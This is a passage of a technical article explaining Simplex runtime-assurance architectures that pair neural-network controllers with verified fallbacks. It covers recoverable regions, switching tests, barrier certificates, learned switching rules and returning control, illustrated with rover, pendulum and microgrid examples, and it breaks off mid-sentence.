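# Simplex architectures for neural network and black-box controllers

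## The original Simplex architecture and its assumptions

The Simplex architecture lets an unverified controller run a physical machine safely. Engineers pair the controller with a simpler fallback that they have proved safe, and a monitor switches to the fallback before the unverified controller can bring the machine into a state from which the fallback can't recover. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and their colleagues developed the design in the 1990s. It is a form of runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe by monitoring it as it runs, because proving everything about it beforehand is too hard.

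Simplex was originally meant to let engineers install new control software on a running system, and had nothing to do with machine learning. New software may contain bugs that only show up in operation, so the old, trusted controller stays ready as a backup. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated the method on a plasma process that semiconductor makers use to deposit thin films. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, presented the idea to a wider software audience. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reliability depends more on a simple core that protects the system's critical functions than on building several different versions of the same software. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a technique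 for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Researchers have since used neural networks (functions with many adjustable numbers set during training) as the unverified controller, and some no longer require the fallback to be verified. Each change removes or weakens an assumption of the original design, so it helps to know what those assumptions are and where the safety proof uses them.

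### The plant, the two controllers and the decision module

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant's state is a list of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment. For a small wheeled rover, the state includes position, heading and speed. Control software runs in a loop. In each pass, called a control step, it reads the state, computes a command such as an acceleration, sends the command to the motors and waits for the next step. A control step typically lasts a fraction of a second.

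A Simplex system has two controllers. Engineers design the advanced controller for performance, such as speed, fuel economy or finishing a mission on time. The baseline controller only has to keep the plant safe. At each control step, a decision module chooses which controller's command to send to the plant. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017), the plant stays safe even if the advanced controller has bugs, because engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module before the system runs.

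A decision module that blocks the advanced controller's command only when it predicts that the plant's next state is unsafe can act too late, because physical systems have inertia. Suppose a rover is travelling at 0.8 m/s towards a wall 0.15 m away, with a control step of 0.1 s and brakes that can slow it by 1.6 m/s². If the rover keeps going, it covers 0.08 m in the next step and ends up 0.07 m from the wall. The module allows this because there is no collision, but the rover needs 0.2 m to stop, so it would have hit the wall even if it had braked at once.

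### The recoverable region

The decision module therefore needs to know whether the baseline controller could still save the plant from the next state. The set of states from which it can do so is the recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it formally. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the plant is in state s and receives command a. Let β(s) be the command that the baseline controller computes in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states for which both of these hold:

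- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R;
- R and U have no state in common.

The two conditions mean that the baseline controller keeps the plant's state in R if that state starts there, and that no state in R is unsafe. The baseline controller can therefore keep the plant safe forever from any state in R, even though each condition concerns only a single step or a single state.

The recoverable region R depends on both the plant and the baseline controller. A rover whose baseline controller can only brake has a smaller recoverable region than the same rover with one that can also swerve. Many states are safe but not recoverable. The rover 0.15 m from the wall, for example, hasn't hit anything yet, but its state is outside R.

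Phan and colleagues work the region out for a disc-shaped rover that has to reach a target in a field of obstacles. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, maximum braking of 1.6 m/s², and 32 distance sensors spaced evenly around its edge. From speed v, the braking distance is

v² / (2 × 1.6),

which at top speed is 0.64 / 3.2 = 0.2 m. The designers also want the rover to stop at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle. Finally, they add 0.01 m because an obstacle can stick out slightly between the lines of sight of two neighbouring sensors. The sum is 0.41 m. At full speed, the fallback has to take over before any obstacle is nearer than that.

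The limit shrinks as the rover slows down. At 0.4 m/s the braking distance is 0.05 m, so the rover may come within 0.26 m of an obstacle, and at a standstill it may be as close as 0.21 m. Braking never takes the rover out of this region, because as the rover brakes over a distance d, the nearest obstacle gets closer by at most d and the remaining braking distance falls by exactly d. The rover's spare room therefore never decreases.

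Phan and colleagues also study a plant with a different kind of inertia, an artificial pancreas that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin pushes blood glucose dangerously low, and the controller cannot remove insulin from the body. The most a fallback can do is turn the pump off. A state is recoverable here if blood glucose would stay at 4 mmol/L or above with the pump off, which the designers check by simulation.

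### Why the plant stays safe

The decision module applies a test, the forward switching condition, to the advanced controller's command. The condition must be true whenever the command would take the plant out of the recoverable region in the next step. It may also be true when switching is unnecessary, which reduces performance but not safety. There are several ways to build such a test.

The safety argument is then an induction over control steps. Assume the plant starts in R, and suppose it is in R at some later step.

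- If the advanced controller's command would keep the plant in R, then the next state is in R whichever controller's command goes through.
- If the command would take the plant out of R, the forward switching condition is true and the baseline controller's command goes through instead. By the definition of R, the next state is again in R.

So the plant is in R at every step, and R contains no unsafe state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) proves safety for groups of robots by applying the same split into cases to each robot and its neighbours.

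The argument does not depend on what the advanced controller does. Its two cases cover any command, whether it comes from an excellent planner or a random number generator. The proof establishes only safety, so it also holds for a rover that stops in front of the first obstacle and stays there.

### Finding the region for linear plants

Braking distance is easy to calculate by hand, but for many plants it isn't obvious what the fallback should do, let alone from which states it will succeed. The classical example is the inverted pendulum, a rod on a cart that must keep moving to hold the rod upright.

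There is a general method for designing a baseline controller for a linear plant, which is a plant whose state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu, where u is the command and A and B are fixed matrices. For an inverted pendulum, A describes how gravity tips the rod and B how the motor pushes back. The baseline controller computes u = Kx, where K is a matrix called the gain. Seto and Sha applied the method to an inverted pendulum in a 1999 technical report. According to the slides *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid* (2014), the designer supplies A, B and the limits that the plant must respect, and a solver returns K and a second matrix P. Under u = Kx, the number xᵀPx always decreases, and the plant meets every limit as long as xᵀPx is below 1.

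The states with xᵀPx ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid centered on the balanced position, where xᵀPx is zero. The baseline controller always reduces xᵀPx, so a plant that starts inside the ellipsoid never leaves it.

Two kinds of condition go into the solver. The first makes the height decrease. Differentiating xᵀPx along the plant's motion gives xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x, so the designer requires

(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) ≺ 0,

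where M ≺ 0 means that xᵀMx is negative for every x other than zero. The other kind keeps the ellipsoid within the limits. If a limit has the form cᵀx ≤ 1, the whole ellipsoid respects it exactly when cᵀP⁻¹c ≤ 1.

There is a snag: K and P are both unknown, and the first condition multiplies them together, which makes the search hard. Control theorists get round this with a change of variables. With Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, the conditions become

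AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0 and cᵀQc ≤ 1.

The conditions are now linear in the unknowns, so they are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software solves reliably. Limits on motor power can be written in the same form. The solver can also look for the largest ellipsoid that meets all the conditions. The designer then computes the gain as K = YQ⁻¹.

A simplified pendulum shows what the answer looks like. Leave out the cart's position, and measure time in units that make gravity's effect equal to 1 (about a third of a second for a one-metre pendulum). The tilt θ, in radians, then accelerates at θ + u for small tilts. Take the gain u = −3θ − 2ω, where ω is the rate of tilt. The height function 4θ² + 2θω + ω² then falls at the rate 4θ² + 2ω². Suppose the tilt must never exceed 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The largest ellipse of this shape that respects the limit is the set of states where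 the height function is at most 0.12. (Dividing by 0.12 puts it in the form xᵀPx ≤ 1.)

Suppose the rod is tilted by 0.15 radians. If it is swinging back towards upright at a rate of 0.2, the height function is 0.07 and the state is inside the ellipse. If it is swinging outwards at the same rate, the height function is 0.19 and the state is outside. The tilt alone doesn't determine whether the state is inside, for the same reason that the rover's distance from the wall isn't enough on its own.

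The ellipse also leaves out some recoverable states. Solving the equation of motion for the state outside it shows that the fallback would catch the rod at about 0.18 radians, within the limit. A decision module that relies on the ellipse will therefore sometimes switch unnecessarily, but the test takes very little computation, since the module only computes one number and compares it with 1.

There is no such general method for nonlinear plants. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that if the dynamics or the constraints are nonlinear, there is no direct way to create a trusted baseline controller and decision module, and that this has kept the traditional design from wider use. The linear method works because one matrix inequality shows that the height decreases at all states, and because a bowl of this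 simple shape exists whenever some gain K stabilises the plant. With nonlinear dynamics, the designer has to show that the height decreases at each state separately, without knowing in advance what shape the bowl should have.

Engineers can approximate a nonlinear plant by a linear one near a resting point, as the pendulum example does for small tilts. The approximation gets worse further from that point, so the proof covers only a limited area around it. Mehmood and colleagues point out that using such a local controller directly as the fallback would confine the plant to that potentially small area. The rover avoids this problem only because it can safely stop, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

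### The seven assumptions

The proof and the design method depend on assumptions that later variants of Simplex change. The first five are needed for safety, and the last two describe how the original architecture treats the advanced controller.

1. Engineers have verified the baseline controller offline, before the system runs. They prove that it keeps the plant safe from every state in a known recoverable region, and they do so for a fixed set of unsafe states. Shen and Wang (2025), in *Emergency-Brake Simplex*, point out that the guarantee fails if the unsafe set changes during operation and comes to overlap the region.
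2. The decision module is correct. If it ever lets through a command that takes the plant out of the recoverable region, the induction breaks at that step.
3. The model of the plant is correct. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that physical failures can change the plant's dynamics so that the original design no longer works. If the rover's brakes wore down to half their strength, its braking distance at full speed would be 0.4 m, and a rover that began to brake at the 0.41 m limit could use up its entire safety gap.
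4. The system knows the plant's state accurately. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, and they note that reconstructing it from past readings is possible but error-prone.
5. The checks finish within the control step, on a computer that is working. A correct answer that arrives late can't stop the command it was about.
6. The advanced controller is opaque, and nothing corrects it. The decision module looks only at the commands that come out, and an override leaves the controller exactly as it was.
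7. Control does not return automatically. After a switch, the baseline controller stays in charge until a person re-enables the advanced controller.

Descriptions of the original Simplex architecture differ on how the advanced controller regains control. Shen and Wang write that the conventional system hands control back once the state is far enough inside the stable region. Phan and colleagues cite two early Simplex papers in which the advanced controller stays disabled until someone manually turns it back on, and they list automatic return as one of their own design's additions. Manual re-enabling makes sense for software upgrades, where an engineer would want to find the bug before trying the new software again.

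### What a neural network changes

The proof does not assume that the advanced controller is correct, so a neural network can take that role without any change to the proof. This is a large part of Simplex's appeal. Mehmood and colleagues observe that neural network controllers often work well in practice but are difficult to verify before use, and Simplex does not require that verification. Assumptions 2 and 3 also stay the same, because neither the switching test nor the plant model describes the network.

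The network does make the assumptions about the computer and the sensors harder to satisfy. If it shares hardware with the trusted parts, a hang or crash in the network program could stop the decision module too, violating assumption 5. A network can also work directly from raw sensor readings, such as camera images, but the baseline controller and the decision module still need an accurate state (assumption 4), so the system must have some way to provide one.

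Assumptions 6 and 7 fit neural networks least well, though the reason to drop them is performance more than safety. If they were kept, a network that drives well nearly all the time would be replaced by the fallback for the rest of the mission after one bad choice, and a rover whose fallback only brakes would never reach its target. A network that regains control unchanged may repeat its mistake. Unlike most software, it can learn from examples of its own errors, and each override by the decision module supplies one.

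However, using a neural network as the baseline controller makes assumption 1 hard to justify. The induction relies on the baseline controller keeping the state inside R, and nobody has a proof that a typical trained network does this.

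## Detecting an unsafe command from the network in time

A neural network's command reaches the decision module as a few numbers, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. Using the plant's state and a model of the plant, the module can calculate where the command would take the plant by the end of the control step, without any information about how the network computed the command.

Looking more than one step ahead is harder because the module must also predict the network's later commands, which means working out what the network could output over a whole set of states. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) wrote that methods for doing so were limited to simple feed-forward networks and became complex for the convolutional networks that process camera images. A test that looks only one step ahead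 doesn't need these predictions, but it relies on the fallback to keep the system safe after that step.

### What the test has to catch

The safety argument for the original design treats control as a sequence of separate states, one per step. A real plant also moves between them. A drone could clip a cable halfway through a step and be clear of it by the end. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, therefore define a forward switching condition in terms of the whole step. Suppose the plant is in a recoverable state x and the network proposes the command u. The condition must be true if applying u for one control period could

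- take the plant into an unsafe state at any moment during the step, or
- leave the plant outside the recoverable region when the step ends.

A test that is always true meets the definition, but the network then never controls the system. The designer therefore needs a test that meets the definition and is true as rarely as possible.

Checking a fixed number of steps ahead for unsafe states avoids computing the recoverable region, which can be hard, but it can let through a command from which the fallback cannot recover. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state plant. In the starting state, the fallback keeps the plant where it is, while the untrusted controller moves it to a middle state, from which both controllers lead to the unsafe state. A module that looks one step ahead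 finds only the middle state, which is safe, and lets the command through. Looking two steps ahead would catch this case, but any fixed horizon would miss a long enough chain of safe states with no way back.

Miller and colleagues' simulations are weaker evidence than the example. Some runs ended in collisions, but only in a cruise-control scenario, the one scenario where they had checked the recoverable region instead of just the unsafe states. Those runs could have ended in collisions because they started outside the region.

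### Margins, simulation and reachable sets

The rover from the previous section shows how three kinds of test differ. It is travelling at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, its nearest obstacle is 0.45 m away, and the network's proposed command is to brake at half strength, 0.8 m/s². At top speed, the rover must be at least 0.41 m from the nearest obstacle to be in the recoverable region. Each control step lasts 0.1 s.

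The test that needs the least computation adds a safety margin to the region and does not use the command. The rover covers at most 0.08 m in one step, so if the obstacle is at least 0.49 m away, no command can take the rover out of the region. At 0.45 m the module switches, even though the network is already braking.

The module can instead simulate one step with the network's actual command. The rover slows to 0.72 m/s and covers 0.076 m, which leaves 0.374 m. Braking from that speed takes 0.162 m, and adding the fixed allowance of 0.21 m brings the limit to 0.372 m, so the command passes with 2 mm to spare. Engineers still use this kind of test. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026), for example, a monitor predicts the future state with a nominal model, a simplified description of the plant that can miss effects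 like wear.

A simulation follows a single trajectory, so it can also be wrong if the state is uncertain. If the rover's distance reading could be off by 1 cm, the true distance after the step could be 0.364 m, which is outside the recoverable region. The module can instead compute the reachable set, which contains every state the rover could be in after the step, and switch unless the whole set lies in the recoverable region. In this example it would switch, because the set includes 0.364 m. Computing the exact reachable set is usually impractical, so algorithms compute a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain it. The extra states can cause unnecessary switches but can't make the module miss a dangerous state.

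Unnecessary switches reduce performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a Simplex system for a path-following controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. On a cosine-shaped path, the system didn't need to switch away from the learned controller, and the robot's average speed of 0.543 m/s almost matched that of the learned controller alone. On a square path, the system did switch, and the robot's average speed was lower. A larger safe region would have let the learned controller drive for longer.

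### Computing reachable sets against the clock

A reachable set is only useful if the module finishes computing it before the command is due. In tests by Miller and colleagues on a 2.4 GHz quad-core processor, the computation took about 5 ms for a car following another car and 876 ms for four aircraft following a leader, which is far too slow for many control loops.

Real-time reachability algorithms address this by working within a fixed time budget. They can compute a rough reachable set first and refine it while time remains. In the rover example, with an exact distance reading of 0.45 m, a rough calculation assumes that the rover keeps its highest speed, 0.8 m/s, for the whole step. It covers 0.08 m and ends 0.37 m from the obstacle, just short of the required 0.372 m, so the command fails the check. A finer calculation splits the step into quarters and uses the highest speed in each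 one: 0.8, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74 m/s. The rover covers at most 0.077 m and ends at least 0.373 m away, so the command passes.

If the time budget runs out after the rough calculation, the module switches unnecessarily. If it runs out before any set is ready, the module also has to switch, which is still safe because the previous step's check left the plant in a recoverable state. Running out of time therefore reduces performance but not safety, provided that a timer independent of the calculation forces the switch.

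Ramakrishna and colleagues describe an algorithm that combines run-time reachability analysis with the matrix-inequality method from the previous section. The combination helps when the pendulum is outside the ellipse but the fallback could still recover it. A module that relies on the ellipse alone would switch to the fallback there, but one that also computes the reachable set under the fallback can leave the network in control for longer if it confirms that the rod would return to the ellipse without exceeding the limit.

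Musau, Hamilton and colleagues applied the approach to learned controllers in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (2022). Miller and colleagues cite this work as an example of computing reachable sets while the system runs. They warn that the method isn't safe if the module compares the set only with the unsafe states, as their three-state plant illustrates. Comparing the set with the recoverable region removes the problem.

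### Barrier certificates

Barrier Certificate-based Simplex, designed by Damare and colleagues, predicts a single number instead of the reachable set. That number is the value of a barrier certificate h, a function of the state that must meet two conditions.

1. h(x) is negative in every unsafe state x.
2. While the baseline controller drives, ḣ(x) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0 in every state. Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the plant moves, and σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0, such as σ(h) = 3h.

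The second condition lets h fall while it is positive, but the smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it can't fall at all. If h is positive when the baseline controller takes over, it therefore stays positive. By the first condition, no state with positive h is unsafe, so all states with h > 0 are recoverable.

Damare and colleagues also list the condition that h is non-negative in every state outside the unsafe set. The safety argument doesn't depend on this condition, which, taken literally, would make practically every safe state recoverable. That is false for most plants with inertia.

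The pendulum's ellipse fits this scheme. The function

h = 0.12 − (4θ² + 2θω + ω²)

is positive inside the ellipse and rises whenever the baseline controller drives, away from the balanced position. Barrier certificates can also describe regions with less regular shapes. Damare and colleagues implement two ways to find one. In one, an optimizer starts from an ellipse-like region and expands it step by step, allowing the shape to change. It requires the plant's equations to be polynomials, though some other equations can be rewritten as polynomials. In the other, they train a small neural network to serve as h and then check the two conditions with an exact solver. If the check fails, the solver returns evidence that guides further training. The switching test is the same either way.

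### Predicting the barrier one step ahead

The module needs to know whether h will still be positive after one control period η if the network's command u goes through. It could simulate the plant, but Damare and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's future value from its current value and its rates of change. Write h⁽ⁱ⁾(x, u) for the i-th time derivative of h in state x under command u. The prediction is

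ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + h⁽¹⁾(x, u) η + h⁽²⁾(x, u) η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾(x, u) ηⁿ/n!

The designer uses the chain rule to compute the derivatives from the formula for h and the plant's equations of motion. At run time the module only has to evaluate the resulting formula.

Cutting off the expansion after n terms leaves an error. By Taylor's theorem, it equals the next term, with the derivative taken at some unknown moment during the step. The module doesn't know that moment, so the designer uses the worst case over all admissible states, which are those where every state variable lies within a fixed operating range:

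λ(u) = the largest value of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(x, u)| ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! over all admissible x.

This bound holds only if the plant stays among the admissible states for the whole step. To ensure this, Damare and colleagues shrink the operating range. For each variable, they find the fastest rise and the fastest fall that u could cause in any admissible state, and multiply both by η to get the largest possible rise and fall during the step. They lower the upper limit by that rise and raise the lower limit by that fall. A plant that starts the step within these tighter limits can't leave the original range before the step ends.

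The module switches to the baseline controller if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or x is outside the tighter limits.

Here is the test on the pendulum. The rod is tilted by 0.1 radians and momentarily still, so h = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. The control period is 0.1 time units, about 0.03 seconds for a one-metre pendulum. Suppose the network proposes u = 1, a push away from upright. The first derivative of h is −0.22 and the second is −3.3, so the prediction with n = 2 is

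ĥ = 0.08 − 0.22 × 0.1 − 3.3 × 0.01/2 = 0.0415.

Let the admissible states be those with a tilt of at most 0.2 and a rate of at most 0.5 in either direction. The largest third derivative there is about 31, so λ = 31 × 0.001/6 ≈ 0.005. Subtracting λ from the predicted h leaves about 0.036, which is positive. The tilt can change by at most 0.05 in one step, so the tighter limit on tilt is 0.15, which the rod meets. The rod also meets the limit on its rate, so the command goes through. Solving the equations of motion exactly gives h = 0.0401 after the step, so the prediction was off by 0.0014, well within the bound λ. If the network proposed u = 3 instead, the prediction would be −0.09 and the module would switch.

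### Is the test sound?

If neither part of the test is true, the state is within the tighter limits, so the plant stays admissible during the step and λ(u) bounds the prediction error. The true value of h at the end of the step is therefore at least ĥ(x, u) − λ(u), which is positive, so the plant ends the step in a recoverable state.

The definition also requires that the plant avoid unsafe states during the step, and the proof has a gap here. Damare and colleagues apply the same lower bound to every moment of the step, but ĥ(x, u) predicts h only at the end. If h changes during a step as 1 − 6s + 6s², where s runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, it equals 1 at both ends and the test passes. Halfway through, however, h is −0.5, and the plant could be in an unsafe state.

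The published test doesn't rule out a dip below zero during the step, although one is unlikely with a control period of a few milliseconds. The prediction is a polynomial in time, so the module can easily rule out such dips by checking that the prediction's smallest value over the whole step, minus λ(u), is positive. This works because the error at any earlier moment is at most λ(u), since less time has elapsed.

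### How early the test switches on a microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested their design on a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. The microgrid has solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery, and it was modeled in RTDS, a real-time power system simulator. The controllers regulate the voltage at the solar panels' inverter, and that voltage has to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. The baseline controller is a droop controller, a standard design in power engineering. The advanced controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the system can retrain it during operation.

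The barrier certificates are polynomials whose size grows with the number of power sources, from 41 terms for the solar panels alone to 67 with the diesel generator and 92 with the battery as well. The control period is 3.2 ms, the longest time step that RTDS allows. The network ran on a computer outside the simulator, and a round trip to it took 4.34 ms, so each command arrived one period late. The delay can hurt performance but doesn't affect the safety argument, because the module tests each command against the plant's current state.

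To measure how early the test triggers a switch, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a dummy controller that pushes the voltage steadily up. They used only the solar panels, connected to the main grid, and a fourth-order Taylor expansion. Each of 100 runs started from a random voltage within 1% of the target. On average, the module switched at step 127.4, about 9 ms before the voltage would have crossed its limit at step 130.2. The average voltage at the switch was 0.4921 kV, 0.46% below the limit of 0.4944 kV.

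Part of that gap may be unavoidable, because an ideal test would switch before the plant becomes unrecoverable, which can happen before the voltage crosses its limit. Damare and colleagues compare the switch with the moment of violation, so their figure, if anything, overstates how much earlier than necessary the test switches. However, the dummy controller is a mild case because it gives the same command at every step and the voltage rises smoothly. A network that suddenly gives an extreme command would be a harder test of the bounds.

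The trained network rarely triggered the module's test, and never did in 100 ordinary runs for each set of power sources. Damare and colleagues then used an attack algorithm to search for small changes to the network's input that would cause an unsafe command. The attack succeeded in at most 0.008% of attempts, and when it did, the module switched in time.

Damare and colleagues derived the barrier certificates from a MATLAB model and ran the experiments on the more realistic RTDS model. The two models' voltages differed by 0.04% to 0.12% on average, depending on the power sources, and by 0.21% at most. These differences are smaller than the 0.46% gap, but the proof assumes the model is exact. The later *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* covers plants that the designer can model only approximately, as long as the model's error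 has a known bound. A test can then subtract the largest change in h that the model error could cause in one step, just as it subtracts λ(u).

The later version also covers hybrid systems, which have several modes with different equations. A battery, for example, behaves differently when charging and discharging. The original experiments included only runs in which the battery stayed in one mode. In the later experiments, the switch again came, on average, only a few control periods before a violation.

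### A learned driver in traffic

On a road, the unsafe states move with the other vehicles, whereas a microgrid's voltage limits are fixed. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proposes Simplex-Drive, a Simplex design for this setting. The advanced controller is a driving policy trained with deep reinforcement learning, and the fallback uses velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision with another vehicle if that vehicle kept its current velocity.

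Suppose a car is following a lorry that is travelling at 20 m/s in the same lane. Any speed above 20 m/s in that lane eventually leads to a collision, so those speeds belong to the lorry's velocity obstacle. Every other nearby vehicle has one too. The fallback looks for a velocity outside all of them, for example by slowing to 20 m/s or moving into an empty lane.

The basic form of this fallback assumes that other vehicles keep their velocities. If the lorry brakes hard, a velocity that was safe a moment ago may become unsafe. Designers can enlarge the velocity obstacles to allow for braking, but this makes the driving more cautious.

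*Runtime assurance of learning based lane changing control* pairs a learned lane-changing controller with a fallback that is safe by construction, and includes a formal proof that the decision module avoids collisions. In simulated highway traffic, the system also maintained considerable efficiency at different traffic volumes.

### Learning when to switch

In all of these designs, engineers write the switching test. Miller and colleagues instead train a neural network to decide when to switch. They want to keep the untrusted controller in control as much as possible, and they show that a test based on the recoverable region can be needlessly strict. In a variant of their three-state plant, the untrusted controller can return the plant from the middle state to the start. The fallback still leads from the middle state to disaster, so the recoverable region contains only the starting state.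 The test therefore always blocks the untrusted controller, even though that controller could run the plant safely forever.

They train the decision network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each step in which the untrusted controller drives and a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. Rewards count for less the later they come: a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. If the plant has n states and the largest reward per step is r, the penalty is

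r / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

Any policy can collect at most r/(1 − γ) in total. A fixed switching rule that leads to an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, because otherwise it would repeat a state and cycle forever. The penalty therefore outweighs all possible rewards, and the total is negative. A safe rule never has a negative total. So if the best achievable total isn't negative, the rule that achieves it is safe, and no safe rule uses the untrusted controller better.

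The guarantee doesn't carry over to the trained network because reinforcement learning may not find the best rule, and because Miller and colleagues replace n in the formula with the length of a training episode, at most 400 steps. With their γ of 0.995, this gives a penalty of about 1,500, whereas a plant with a million states would need a penalty with more than 2,000 digits. The smaller penalty outweighs the rewards only within one episode, so it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens later.

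The evidence for the network's safety is experimental. Miller and colleagues tested the network after each round of training and kept the best-performing version among those that were safe. That version then had no safety violations in 100 random scenarios for each of five tasks. Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

The learned module decides faster than modules that use simulation or reachable sets, and it often lets the untrusted controller drive more of the time. This table compares the three modules by time per decision and by the share of time that the untrusted controller drove, for the starting conditions used in training.

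| Task | Simulation | Reachable set | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.9 ms, 70% | 4.9 ms, 12% | 3.6 ms, 54% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 6.8 ms, 69% | 40 ms, 36% | 3.3 ms, 53% |
| The same with an obstacle | 27 ms, 52% | 97 ms, 78% | 3.4 ms, 53% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 361 ms, 66% | 193 ms, 65% | 3.8 ms, 89% |
| Four followers, one obstacle | not reported | 876 ms, 54% | 6.2 ms, 47% |

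The learned module needs only a few milliseconds for every task, but the reachable-set module lets the untrusted controller run for longer in two of them, the single vehicle with an obstacle and the fleet of four aircraft. Miller and colleagues conclude that their training found safe but not optimal rules for those two tasks.

A learned rule can also lose the original architecture's guarantee that safety doesn't depend on the untrusted controller. In the modified three-state plant, the best rule leaves the untrusted controller in control all the time, and whenever the plant is in the middle state, only that controller can keep it safe. The plant therefore stays safe only if the controller behaves as it did when the rule was trained. If engineers update the controller, or if it is a neural network that learns during operation, the rule may no longer be safe.

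### Blending two commands

Switching abruptly between controllers can cause harm of its own. Ramakrishna and colleagues give the example of a pacemaker, where a jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute could make the patient dizzy. In their weighted Simplex strategy, the plant receives a mixture of the two commands:

command = w₁ × advanced command + w₂ × baseline command, where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The original Simplex architecture is a special case of blending, where one controller's command always has weight 1 and the other's has weight 0. Here a reinforcement-learning program adjusts the weights as the system runs, and is rewarded for performance and penalized for breaking constraints. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested this strategy on a small remote-controlled car, with a convolutional network steering from camera images and a conventional lane-detection program as the baseline controller. With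 the blended commands, the car left the track 60% less often than when the network drove alone, and it reached a higher speed of 0.4 m/s.

The safety argument for Simplex relies on the fallback's own command keeping the plant in the recoverable region, so it doesn't cover a blend of the network's and the fallback's commands. A blend can be worse than either command. If the network steers left around a box and the fallback steers right, the average steers into the box. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend their blending strategy only for systems that can tolerate occasional violations, and their evidence is the car's measured performance.

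Blended commands can still be proven safe. The forward switching condition works for any command, so a decision module can apply it to the mixture and fall back to the pure baseline command if the mixture fails. Miller and colleagues describe a related method, active set invariance filtering, which uses barrier functions to move the untrusted command towards the fallback's command when it might violate safety. They class the method as safe, though designers may struggle to construct the barrier when they don't know the unsafe states in advance.

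## Returning control to the network

In early Simplex systems, the fallback stayed in charge after a switch until a person re-enabled the advanced controller, because that controller might have a bug. With a neural network, this rule means losing a lot of performance after one mistake. In the microgrid experiments by Damare and colleagues, with only the solar panels connected, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 ms on average, compared with 102.3 ms for the baseline controller. After that, the voltage strayed about four times as far from the target under the baseline controller. The rover would lose even more performance. Its fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe heading and drives on, so the rover would wander among the obstacles instead of going to its target. Phan and colleagues add that automatic return lets engineers build a simpler fallback, which only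 has to keep the plant safe until the network takes over again.

### Why control flips back and forth

The simplest return rule gives control back as soon as the forward switching condition is false. The rover example shows a problem with this rule. The rover's spare room is its distance from the nearest obstacle minus the smallest recoverable distance at its current speed. At 0.8 m/s the smallest recoverable distance is 0.41 m, so a rover 0.45 m from a wall has 0.04 m of spare room. Suppose the network always proposes to hold the current speed. Doing so for one 0.1 s step would use up 0.08 m, so the fallback takes over.

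Braking uses none of the spare room. After three steps of braking, the speed is 0.32 m/s, and holding that speed for one step would use only 0.032 m of the room. The forward condition is now false, so the network regains control. One step later, only 0.008 m of room is left and the condition is true again, so the fallback takes over after the network has driven for a tenth of a second.

Rapid switching between the network and the fallback keeps the network from controlling the plant long enough to be useful and makes the commands jump at each switch, though it doesn't endanger the plant if the module checks every command. Designers therefore make the return test, called the reverse switching condition, stricter than the negated forward test. Some designs instead keep the fallback in control for a fixed minimum time.

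### Simulating the network before it drives

Phan and colleagues propose two return tests. The first simulates the network driving a model of the plant for T steps and returns control only if the network would not trigger a forward switch in that time. Let π(s) be the network's command in state s. Starting from the current state s₀, the module computes

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, π(sₖ)),

and the return test is true if the forward condition is false for the command π(sₖ) in every state from s₀ to s_T. Phan and colleagues use T = 10 for the inverted pendulum and the artificial pancreas.

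In the rover example, the simulation would predict the second switch, and the fallback would stay in control. If the network instead proposed turning away from the wall, the test could return control to the network at once. However, the prediction is only as accurate as the plant model. If the plant behaves randomly, Phan and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a probabilistic model checker, which may take too much computation.

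Their appendix describes the pendulum's test differently, as a check that the simulation contains no safety violations. Taken literally, that is a weaker test, because a plant can stay safe for ten steps even when the fallback can no longer keep it safe.

### Waiting until the state is far from the boundary

The second test returns control once the plant's state is far enough from the states where the module would switch to the fallback. For the rover, the nearest obstacle must be at least

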